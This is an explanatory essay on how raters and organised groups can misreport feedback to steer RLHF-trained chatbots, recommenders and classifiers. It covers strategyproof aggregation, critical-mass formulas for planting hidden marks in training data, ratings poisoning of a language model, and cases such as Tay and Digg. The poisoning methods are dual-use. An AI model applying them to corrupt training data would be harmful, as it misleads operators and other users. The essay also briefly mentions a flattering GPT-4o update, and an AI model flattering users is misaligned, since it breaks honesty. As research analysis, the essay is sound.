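People who reward a flattering answer are at least reporting what they enjoyed, but when users want different things from a shared default, some may do better by reporting something false. Suppose five users of a chatbot want answers of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 sentences, and the operator sets the default to the average of the lengths they ask for. If they are all honest, the default is 5.4 sentences. If the user who wants 6 asks for 9 instead, the default rises to exactly 6. She gets what she wants, and the three users who want shorter answers are worse off. The problem here is a false report rather than a shortage of feedback, since all five users gave some.

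The operator could instead use the median (the middle value), which is 5 if everyone is honest. The user who wants 6 is already above the median, so it stays at 5 whether she asks for 6, 9 or 90. If she asks for less than 5, the median falls and she is worse off. The others can't gain either, because a user can move the median only by reporting a length on the far side of it, which moves it away from what she wants. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The median is strategyproof here because each user has one favourite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it. But the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest requests are. If the last user wanted 90 sentences rather than 9, the default would still be 5.

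If all five users misreport what they want in order to shift the average, their lies may largely cancel out. Suppose they can ask for anything from 1 to 10 sentences and keep adjusting to one another's requests. They stop when the users who want 3 and 4 both ask for 1, those who want 6 and 9 both ask for 10, and the one who wants 5 asks for 3. The average is then 5, the same as the median of what they actually want. But the operator would wrongly conclude that almost everyone wants either very short or very long answers.

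### An election by another name

A chatbot's reward model often learns from raters' choices between two answers rather than numerical ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree and the pairs are chosen at random, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. In a Borda election, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The equivalent for a chatbot's answer is its average win rate against the alternatives.

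Suppose three of five users prefer short answers to long ones, two prefer long to short, and all of them like poems least. Short answers win 60% of comparisons with long ones and 100% with poems, an average of 80%. Long answers win 40% and 100%, an average of 70%, so short answers come first. Now suppose the two users who prefer long answers falsely choose poems over short answers. Short answers then win only 60% of their comparisons with poems, and their average falls to 60%. Long answers stay at 70% and come first, although three of the five users still prefer short ones.

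Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer that raters have the same incentive, but did not test whether they act on it. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that operators can end up using the Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

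Honest comparisons can also fail a minority that cares a great deal, because they don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. It asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The majority gains a little convenience, while some poorer students never learn how to afford college.

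### One dishonest rater

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much damage a dishonest rater can do. In its model, each of k raters judges an answer by features such as brevity and warmth, and gives each feature a private weight. The operator estimates these weights from the rater's comparisons, then trains the chatbot to give the answers that raters value most on average. A dishonest rater compares answers as if her weights were different.

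Their simplest example has two raters, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B only 0.75, so the operator chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A appears worthless to her and its total falls to 0.5. The operator then chooses B, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that raters can also manipulate a method that prioritizes the least satisfied rater rather than the average.

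Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value of a chatbot trained to maximise average satisfaction. Suppose a clear answer is worth 1 point to each of four raters and nothing to a fifth. A rhyming answer is worth nothing to the four and 0.01 points to the fifth, for reasons unrelated to rhyme. If the fifth rater pretends to love rhyme so much that the rhyming answer seems worth 4.01 points to her, the operator chooses it, and the total value to the five raters falls from 4 points to 0.01.

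### Why no strategyproof method is always good

A strategyproof method, which gives raters no incentive to lie, can fall far short of the best possible total value. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any such method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of that value, where k is the number of raters. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since the limit holds even if the operator knows the reported preferences perfectly.

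The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. The theorem covers rules that let voters rank the candidates in any order, always pick a single winner without using chance, and allow at least three candidates to win. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any such election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer, and each voter becomes a rater who values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof RLHF method would then give a strategyproof way to run the election. By the theorem, such a method must either follow one rater's preferences alone or never choose more than two different answers.

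A method that always picks one rater's favourite answer can turn out very badly, and so can a method that can only ever choose between two answers. Suppose there are five raters and the first method picks an answer that the other four rank last. That answer is worth about 1 in total to the five raters, while the chosen rater's second choice, which the other four like best, would be worth almost 5. If the method can only choose between two answers, all five raters may have their first and second choices outside those two, and the total is then close to 0.

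Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. An operator could pick one rater at random and give the answer she likes best, so nobody would have a reason to lie. But suppose the five raters all have different favourites and the same second choice. Any rater's favourite would be worth about 1 in total to the five raters, while the shared second choice would be worth almost 5. A later version of the theorem covers rules that use chance, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to show that the 1/k limit still applies.

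The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, so it doesn't apply to the median of the five answer lengths, where a user who wants 6 sentences can't prefer 3 to 5.

### A median for chatbots

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose applying the same idea to RLHF. The operator estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow. A rater who likes warmth can't gain much by exaggerating, for the same reason that the user who wants 6 sentences gains nothing by asking for 9.

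Raters still have some incentive to lie, because an error in estimating a rater's weights can make it look as if she dislikes something she likes, and exaggerating protects her against that. The upper bound on her gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

The method also relies on strong assumptions. The operator must know which features matter, and each rater's liking must be a simple weighted sum of them. The operator must also be able to adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers warmer but no longer. Otherwise a rater may gain by lying about one feature to get more of another, as the rater who cared about brevity did when she pretended to dislike warmth.

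Under these assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the chatbot approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This depends on the median taste being close to the average taste, which need not be true when tastes are lopsided. Suppose information about the Pell Grant makes 80 students worse off by 1 point each and 20 others better off by 10 points each. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but the median is a loss of 1, so the median method would leave the grant out too.

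The guarantee also becomes harder to meet as the number of raters grows. With ten times as many raters, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep one part of the possible loss from growing. A small panel might manage this, but most users of a public chatbot make too few comparisons for an operator to estimate their weights.

### From five raters to a million

These worst cases become less realistic as the number of raters grows. In the rhyme example, the liar claims a preference about four times as strong as each of the other raters'. Among a million raters, she would have to claim one about a million times as strong. She can't do this if the operator pools all comparisons and counts them equally, because the most she can do is choose the rhyming answer every time.

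Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analysed this pooled kind of RLHF in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that people choose more consistently the more strongly they feel. Under that assumption, exaggerating always benefits a user slightly. Someone who mildly prefers short answers and would honestly choose them 60% of the time gains by choosing them every time. But her gain is proportional to her share of the comparisons. If she supplies one in a million, her exaggeration raises the chance that the chatbot gives a short answer by 0.4 in a million. If she values a short answer at 1 cent more than a long one and asks 1,000 questions, she gains 0.0004 cents.

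That gain is far too small to make anyone start rating. Someone who is rating anyway can exaggerate without extra effort, but even a slight dislike of lying would outweigh the gain. More elaborate lies, such as voting for poems to defeat short answers, also require the user to know what others prefer. Self-interested users therefore have very little reason to give false feedback, for the same reason that they give no feedback at all.

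If everyone exaggerated, each comparison would become a plain vote for the side the rater prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody could then gain by lying further. On average, the chatbot would behave as if it answered each question by picking a rater at random and following her choice. The operator would still know which side people prefer, but would lose information about how strongly they prefer it.

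In the Borda example, by contrast, two users gained by voting for the side they liked less. The results differ because the operators use the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the chatbot gives each of two answers about as often as raters choose it, so a false vote for poems brings more poems. The Borda operator uses only the style with the highest score. Poems have no chance of winning, so voting for them is safe. RLHF usually lies somewhere in between, because training favours high-scoring answers without ruling out the rest. The more strongly an operator optimises for high scores, the more useful tactical votes become, but only for users whose votes might change which answer comes first.

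Wojtowicz and colleagues also looked for the extreme disagreements that make strategyproof rules perform badly. They estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. In all four, letting one randomly chosen person decide lost only a limited part of the best achievable total value, although some people still ended up worse off than if a coin toss had decided. These results are reassuring about how much value strategyproof rules lose, but they can't show whether anyone lied, because the researchers assumed the choices were honest.

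The theory of a few strategic raters fits paid annotators better than ordinary users. Meta bases its reward mainly on paid annotators' judgements, and each annotator may supply thousands. An operator can also do more to keep them honest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting each worker's weight after every round, so that honesty brings more influence or pay in the long run. Contracts and test questions with known answers also help, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls such controls infeasible for ordinary anonymous users.

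An annotator who hides her own taste may be doing her job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who apply the designers' judgement to new cases, those who provide evidence about facts, and those who have a say of their own as representatives of the public. An annotator who applies the designers' judgement should set her own taste aside. Her answers are like votes only if she represents the public.

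An ordinary user's false report matters most where few others rate the same item, as with the rarely used drug, or where the system adapts to that user. Users who coordinate can have far more influence than one acting alone.

### What people do when they know how a recommender learns

In a personalised recommender, users' own feedback largely determines what they see next, so they have more reason to choose it strategically. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose every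 song at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from better or worse recommendations.

Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered more gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time mattered more. Some participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but this can't easily explain why people told only about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing.

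The researchers also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Those who expected recommendations gave, on average, 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within five seconds of the start. People who used music recommenders more than once a week probably had more to gain, and the effect on their likes and dislikes was about three times as large as for other participants (4.7 against 1.5). People gave more feedback when they expected to benefit from it, which fits the free-rider argument well.

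The evidence that users give false feedback, rather than just more feedback, comes mainly from a survey after the experiment. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed for fear of getting too many similar ones. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and about 47% of participants clearly described adapting their behaviour on real platforms to shape later recommendations. This figure is rough because the classification varied widely across ten attempts.

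More recent work also suggests that such behaviour is common. Most people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) had tried to shape their own feeds, and 32 had tried to influence other people's. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who chose whom to follow and what to share partly to make their feeds reflect their identity.

Many of these users want the recommender to understand them better, so their false signals may help them. But with collaborative filtering, a listener who pretends to like a song she hated may get the punk she wants while someone with similar taste gets that song. These studies concern people's own feeds, and they provide little evidence that individuals lie to change a chatbot's default for everyone.

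### Ratings with no preference behind them

People can misreport a preference only if they have one, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and may answer differently when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

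Researchers examined 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then studied 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchanges were exactly the same. They judged that in 57% of these, the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on what they noticed. For example, one annotator rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

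These percentages describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't show that most feedback is meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their objection matters most for questions of value, where strategic raters might also have the most to gain. Every strategyproof method is designed to remove the incentive to misreport a true preference. If a rater has no true preference, the method may remove any reason to lie and still leave the operator with a meaningless answer.

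Inconsistent answers do not always cancel out. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful various requests are, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests. They leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

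Filtering out inconsistent raters could even help strategic ones. A rater with no real view may score the same answer 10 one day and 100 the next, and the filter would remove them. A rater who exaggerates on purpose can score it 100 every time, so they would stay and gain influence.

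## How small a group can steer a shared learning system?

One rater among a million has almost no influence on a shared model, however cleverly she misreports her preferences. A group that agrees on what to submit can have much more influence, because its members' data all push the model in the same direction. Hardt and colleagues set out to calculate how large such a group must be to steer the model. They also derived the condition under which a person is better off joining.

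They treat the operator's training data as a mixture. If the collective makes up a share α of users and everyone supplies one example, the operator trains its model on

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀.

Here P₀ is the data users produce when nobody coordinates, and P* is the data members submit after changing it according to an agreed plan. In this theory, the operator does not try to separate the two.

### Outnumbering everyone else with the same mark

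The simplest plan is to plant a signal, as the freelancers with the inconspicuous mark in their CVs do. They want the platform's model to give a chosen label, such as "software developer", to any CV that has the mark. Their success S is the probability that the model does so when someone adds the mark to a randomly chosen CV. If members can change both their CVs and the labels attached to them in the training data, the critical mass α* for a target level of success S* is at most

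Δξ/(1 − S* + Δξ).

The quantity ξ is the share of ordinary CVs that already have the mark. Δ, the *suboptimality gap*, measures how strongly ordinary data support a label other than the target. It is the largest lead that any other label has over the target among ordinary CVs with the mark, and it runs from 0 to 1. This version of the formula assumes an optimal classifier, which gives each CV the label that identical CVs most often have in the training data.

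Suppose one ordinary CV in 1,000 has the mark, the gap is as large as it can be (Δ = 1), and the collective wants 90% success. The critical mass is then at most 0.001/(0.1 + 0.001) = 0.0099, or about 1% of users.

On a platform with 100,000 users, that means about 990 members. Of the other 99,010 users, about 99 have the mark by chance. The model gives a marked CV the wrong label only if at least as many ordinary users as members submitted that same marked CV. Those 99 users can match at most 99 of the members' 990 CVs, so the plan fails for at most 10% of CVs.

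A mark ten times rarer cuts the required share to about 0.1%. If the mark stays the same but the target success rate rises from 90% to 99%, the required share increases to about 9%. These figures are upper limits on the share needed, so a smaller collective may also succeed.

Many people can't choose their own labels. A freelancer can edit her CV, but the platform or its clients may decide which skills to list. Members can then add the mark only if they already have the target label, and the upper limit becomes

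((1 − p)/p) × ξ/(1 − S*),

where p is the lowest probability of the target label for any CV in the ordinary data. With the same mark and the same 90% target, the limit is 1% of users if p is 0.5, 9% if p is 0.1 and 99% if p is 0.01. If some CVs almost never get the target label, the theory promises the collective very little.

### Fewer than 125 CVs

Hardt and colleagues tested these predictions on nearly 30,000 freelancers' CVs, using 25,000 of them for training. In over 2,000 runs, they trained a small language model to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. The collective marked its CVs by inserting an unusual dash after every 20 words.

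When members changed both text and label, they consistently controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs. When they changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the CVs in the target class. Because classes differ in size, this was about 1% of all the data for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the model reliably included the target among a person's skills but didn't reliably rank it first.

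According to the theory, a small p causes this last failure. To test this, the researchers gave random labels to a fraction of the training data, so that every kind of CV sometimes had the target label. Randomising even a small fraction of the labels made the text-only plan much better at controlling the top prediction. Carelessly labelled data from other people can therefore make a model easier to steer. If many chatbot ratings have no stable preference behind them, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, an organised group might benefit in the same way.

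A chatbot user who taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down supplies a label, so people who coordinate their ratings are closer to the easier case, in which the group can set labels. They need a certain share of the ratings, not of the users. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 1% of them give one rating each. About 100 more people giving one rating each would supply 1% of the data, but if everyone rated, it would take about 10,000. When most users free ride by not rating, a smaller organised group can steer the system.

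### One song in a few hundred playlists

The CV experiment measured what happens to people who use a hidden mark, but fans who want a new artist to be heard have to change what the system shows to strangers. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied a collective whose members each add one new song to a playlist they own. The researchers used a model that suggests songs to continue a playlist, which the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. They trained it on 980,000 playlists made by Spotify users.

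Their measure of influence is *amplification*, the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists to which members added it. An amplification of 1 means that the model recommends the song in proportion to its presence in the data.

The effect depended heavily on where members put the song. The system recommends a song only if it ranks among the top candidates for a playlist, so coming close many times achieves nothing. Very small groups did best by putting the new song directly after the least popular song in each playlist. Hardly any other playlists contain that unpopular song, so a single example can greatly change what the model predicts will come next.

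| Share of playlists | Always in first place | At a random position | After the least popular song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 0 | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 0 | 4.3 | 10.7 |

Amplification reached about 25 at most. The paper's results section reports this figure for 0.025% of playlists (about 245), while its introduction reports it for as few as 60 playlists. At 0.025%, the model would recommend the song for about 0.6% of other playlists, 40 times as often as an average song that was equally common in the training data.

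Larger groups did better with a different plan, putting the new song just before songs that were popular among their own playlists, which concentrates members' efforts on similar musical contexts. With 2% of playlists, amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for about a fifth of other people's playlists.

To find the least popular songs, fans need to know what is popular across the whole platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used public stream counts from 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A collective with 1% of playlists still got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and one with 0.1% got about half. So fans could carry out the plan with public data, but somebody would have to collect it and tell each member where to put the song.

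The collective steered the recommender with little loss to other listeners. Even when it had more than 3% of playlists, recommending its song displaced a song that suited the playlist in fewer than 15% of cases, and the losses did not fall on any particular artist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner point out that fans of a star could use the same method to get that artist even more exposure. The test used stored data, so it does not show how listeners would have reacted to the song or whether a streaming service would have noticed the pattern.

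### When members get the instructions wrong

Both experiments assume that every member follows the plan exactly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CV experiment with members who made mistakes, such as using the wrong symbol or putting it in the wrong places. When 0.5% of people were in the collective, frequent mistakes in both symbol and label reduced its success from nearly 100% to below 60%.

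A small, careful group could beat a larger, careless one. With 20,000 training CVs, a collective of 0.25% in which a tenth of members made mistakes had about 45 correct CVs and 5 faulty ones. It did better than a collective of 0.5% in which 40% made mistakes, which had about 60 correct and 40 faulty. The larger group had more correct CVs, so its faulty ones seem to have done harm. They probably weakened the association the group wanted the model to learn by pairing similar-looking marks with random labels.

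Mistakes in the text alone did much less damage once the collective reached 0.5%, and with enough members even a careless group succeeded. But each new recruit might also misunderstand the instructions, so Karan and colleagues suggest that organisers may sometimes gain more from coordinating a small group closely than from expanding it. The mistakes they studied were random and independent, but misleading instructions might cause hundreds of people to make the same mistake.

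### When two groups want different things

A popular platform is likely to attract more than one collective. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups plant signals in the same CV model, each for its own target label. Some pairs of groups that each succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone fell to nearly 25% when they acted at the same time.

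Two groups both fail if they use the same mark for different labels. In one case, success also collapsed even though the groups used different marks. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues suggest that the two marks may have looked similar enough to the model to interfere with each other. Groups that don't know about each other could therefore ruin each other's plans.

*Sync or Sink* also extends the mathematics to this situation. Let α₁ and α₂ be the two groups' shares of users, and let m be the share of the second group's data that has the first group's mark. If the second group always attaches the same rival label to that mark, and the classifier is optimal, the first group's success is at least

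1 − (α₂/α₁)m − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁)Δξ.

The middle term is the competition from the other group, and the last term is the competition from ordinary users, as before. Suppose each group has 1% of users, with Δ = 1 and ξ = 0.001. If the second group never uses the first group's mark, the first is guaranteed about 90% success. If a tenth of the second group's data has the mark, the guarantee falls to about 80%, and if all of it does, there is no guarantee. A rival group of the same size can therefore do far more damage than the 98% of users who aren't organised, because it can use the rare mark on purpose.

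Groups that agree reinforce one another. In the equations of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), collectives with the same target label add to each other's weight for a given mark, while those with a different target subtract from it. In experiments on film recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* found that a group's size affected its success more than the similarity of its members' tastes did.

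### How the operator trains the model

An operator can also make steering harder by changing how it trains the model, without looking for collectives. For example, it can use *differential privacy*, which limits how much anyone can learn from a model about a particular person's data. The operator usually caps how far a single example can push the model at each training step, then adds random noise to the combined push. Both measures weaken the steady push that a collective relies on.

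*Crowding Out The Noise*, published in its final form in 2026, tested this on CVs, handwritten digits, photographs of everyday objects and records of bank customers. In all four cases, stronger privacy meant that the collective needed a larger share of the data for near-perfect success.

Privacy also made some of the models less accurate. With a medium cap, accuracy on photographs fell from 86% without privacy to 61% at the weakest privacy setting and 44% at the strongest. On CVs it fell from 96% to 86% at every setting. On digits it fell only from 100% to between 95% and 97%, and on bank records it barely changed. The paper concludes that a company can't rely on privacy to keep out a determined collective without making its own model uncompetitive. That is convincing for photographs, where accuracy fell sharply, but less so for digits and bank records.

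Privacy could also encourage people to join a collective, because it makes individual members harder to identify. The paper raises this possibility but includes no test of it on real people.

Training a model to be fairer can lower the threshold, the share of data a collective needs to steer it. *Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, a poster by Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, reports early results on two sets of images. On handwritten digits, a collective needed only about 0.1% of the data under ordinary training. On bird photographs, the researchers compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the error for the group on which the model performs worst. The fairer method lowered the threshold because it makes a model more sensitive to small groups, and the model cannot distinguish a neglected minority with unusual data from an organised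 campaign.

Thorough training also helps collectives. In the CV experiment, success rose with the number of times the model went through the data, and the playlist plans worked less well when training stopped early. Operators have good reasons to train thoroughly, so they are unlikely to train less just to resist collectives.

### One user's ratings

Unlike these experiments, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) used chatbot ratings. It found that a single user's ratings could change the claims a language model with 7 billion parameters produced. In this test, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were hostile.

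The result shows that rating buttons can change the content of a model's answers as well as their tone, and that one persistent person can be enough to do this. If one person can supply 200 examples, the number of people involved is a poor measure of critical mass.

But 200 examples would be a far smaller share of a large operator's data. Sharma, McCain and colleagues sampled over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, and 200 hostile ratings would be about 0.04% of a collection that size. Somebody would have to add more than 55,000 to reach 10%.

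Commercial operators also filter user feedback, combine it with other signals such as annotators' judgements, and test new versions before release. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one user could do the same to a commercial chatbot. These measures might not prevent it, however, since OpenAI's tests failed to stop the flattering GPT-4o update.

A small group can probably steer the system most easily on rare topics. For the rarely used drug that gets one rating every eight years, five hostile ratings would outnumber the honest ones for decades. They might still have little effect if the operator relies on annotators or if the reward model learns more from questions about other drugs. Even so, the mathematics of the rare mark suggests that an operator should worry more about a hostile user's share of the ratings on a particular subject than about their share of all ratings.

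### Changing how the system treats everyone

A small group can steer a system with a planted mark because hardly anyone else uses that mark. In the example with 100,000 users, 99.9% of ordinary CVs lack the mark, and nothing the collective does trains the model to treat those CVs differently. A group that wants a chatbot to give everyone shorter answers, or to favour one political party, has to compete with all the other evidence about how the chatbot should answer.

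Suppose 60% of other users prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, and the operator chooses whichever style gets more votes. A collective that always votes for short answers needs more than one-sixth of all votes to win. If everyone else preferred long answers, it would need more than half. It could win with very few members only if other users were almost evenly divided.

Making a model ignore something, which Hardt and colleagues call erasing a signal, can also require a large group. For example, freelancers might want a model to disregard gaps in their employment. Let τ be the largest change this information makes to any label's probability, averaged across CVs. For an optimal classifier, the critical mass is at most τ/((1 − S*)/2 + τ). If τ is only one percentage point and the group wants 90% success (S* = 0.9), this bound is 0.01/(0.05 + 0.01), or about 17% of users. Members must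 also know which label the model would choose without the information, which they can estimate by pooling their data.

Suppose a collective wants to move a whole model towards a chosen target. Let A be how strongly ordinary data would pull the model away from the target, and B how strongly the collective's data can push it back. In a class of models that are simple to optimise, a collective with a share of A/(A + B) is large enough to succeed.

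Suppose an operator sets a chatbot's answer length to the average request, and nobody can ask for more than 10 sentences. Ordinary users want 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 sentences in equal numbers, an average of 5.4. If the members of a collective all ask for 10, they can raise the average to 6 by making up (6 − 5.4)/(10 − 5.4), or 13%, of users. To raise it to 9, they would need to make up (9 − 5.4)/(10 − 5.4), or 78%. A collective needs a much smaller share of users to make a small change, close to what others already want, than to make a large one.

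Modern chatbots don't belong to this simple class. Hardt and colleagues show that a collective can sometimes steer more complicated models to a target it chooses, but only if it can see the model after every training step and adjust its data each time. Users of a commercial chatbot see only the finished versions. The CV and playlist experiments therefore give no reason to think that 1% of users could change a chatbot's general manner or opinions.

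The operator's rules can matter as much as the size of the group. If users could ask for up to 100 sentences, the collective that wants 6 would need only 0.6% of users instead of 13%. If the operator used the median instead of the average, the collective would need about 17%, however many sentences its members asked for.

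## What have organised rating and feedback campaigns achieved?

In the CV and playlist experiments, small groups steered models whose operators never reacted. Real operators have responded to organised campaigns by discarding votes, changing the rules or switching the system off. Most of these campaigns targeted public rankings, where participants can see within hours whether their votes have worked.

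### About a hundred people on Digg

Digg was a social news site with about 30 million visitors a month. Users submitted links and voted to "digg" or "bury" them. How prominently a link appeared depended on these votes, its age and its number of comments. In May 2009, conservative users who thought liberals dominated the site founded a mailing list called the Digg Patriots. Somebody leaked the list's emails in August 2010. In *Bury Until They Change Their Ways*, Peterson analysed nearly 13,000 of them, sent over 11 months.

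Members who spotted a new link they considered liberal emailed it to the list and asked the others to bury it. They also asked one another to digg conservative links. The emails list almost 7,000 targets, or about 20 a day. Because comments helped a link to rise, members told each other not to argue under liberal stories and to provoke arguments under conservative ones. They also traded votes with outsiders, choosing people who voted quickly and reliably, whatever their politics. One member dugg 76,000 links between April 2009 and August 2010, about 150 a day. He or she also submitted over 1,600 articles, a fifth of which reached the front page.

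The group had about 100 members, according to GEM Wiki's *Digg Patriots*, which summarises an investigation by the news site AlterNet. AlterNet found that members could bury 90% of the non-conservative articles from certain sources within three hours. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those articles would have failed anyway. The emails in Gawker's *Is Digg Being Hijacked by a Right-Wing Fringe Group?* are more informative. In one exchange, members took ten minutes to bury a story that had only five diggs. The group made up about one in 300,000 of Digg's monthly visitors, but a new link had so few votes that a dozen people acting together could outnumber the other voters.

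The campaigners had to repeat their effort for every story, so their influence lasted only as long as they kept working. FutureFive's *Digg investigates censorship claim* (2010) reports that Digg opened an investigation after AlterNet exposed them. Softpedia (2010) wrote that an upcoming redesign would make such campaigns impossible.

Peterson calls the campaign user-generated censorship, but he also suggests that the members, who believed they were outnumbered, may have been doing what a political party does when it gets its supporters to the polls. The duplicate accounts that Gawker describes weaken this defence, since a party's supporters get one vote each. Burying also hid stories from people who wanted to read them, which goes beyond giving conservatives a voice. The Digg Patriots therefore come close to capture. It is less clear how far they tilted the front page as a whole, because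 Gawker mentions similarly convincing accusations against left-wing groups.

### How much did Tay learn?

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot meant to learn language from the people who talked to it on Twitter and two messaging apps. It was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

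Much of what Tay tweeted did not require its users to retrain it. CNN (2016) reports that anyone could make Tay tweet whatever they liked by telling it to "repeat after me". Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements, which it could do just by responding to the current conversation. Neither tactic changed how Tay responded to other users.

Some of Tay's offensive replies reached people who hadn't asked for them. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". The article attributes this to what trolls had taught the chatbot. That is plausible, but one reply can't establish it, since similar phrases could have been in the text Microsoft used to build Tay.

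Tay is therefore good evidence that a hostile group can make an operator withdraw a chatbot within a day. It is poor evidence about how much data it takes to change one, because we don't know how many people Microsoft's "subset" included or what share of the 96,000 tweets they sent. Microsoft said in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. The attackers got no lasting result and other users lost the chatbot, which makes this sabotage rather than capture.

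Microsoft had some reason to be confident, because about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, its chatbot in China. But a company can learn little about how hostile users will behave from friendly ones, however many there are.

### Review bombs and the rule changes of 2019

Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games, gives each game a score based on players' reviews. A *review bomb* is a flood of negative reviews posted in a short time to lower that score. Gamereactor gives the example of two older Metro games, which players review-bombed because the next game in the series, *Metro Exodus*, was going to be sold only at a rival shop. Thousands of angry players can join such a campaign after reading a news story, without a mailing list, so it is hard to say how many take part or whether anyone is leading them.

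In 2019, Valve began removing "off-topic" review bombs from Steam's game review scores. Valve treats a complaint as off-topic if it has no bearing on how happy future buyers would be with the game, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*. The reviews stay up, and users can choose to see a score that includes them.

Suppose 9,000 of a game's 10,000 reviews are positive. In one fortnight, 2,000 protesters post negative reviews and 100 other players post ordinary ones, of which 90 are positive. The score falls from 90% to 75%. Valve then excludes every review from that fortnight, including the 100 ordinary ones, and the score returns to 90%. Valve accepted this loss because it could not read every review, and it described review bombs as "temporary distortions", according to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*.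 For most games, losing 100 reviews makes little difference, but it would matter if an update had broken the game that same fortnight.

Deciding what is off-topic is harder. Valve counts complaints about copy protection and changes to licence terms as off-topic, although both can affect whether someone who bought a game enjoys it. Players who organise over these issues may be telling buyers something useful, but the rule excludes their reviews from the score along with those driven by a grudge.

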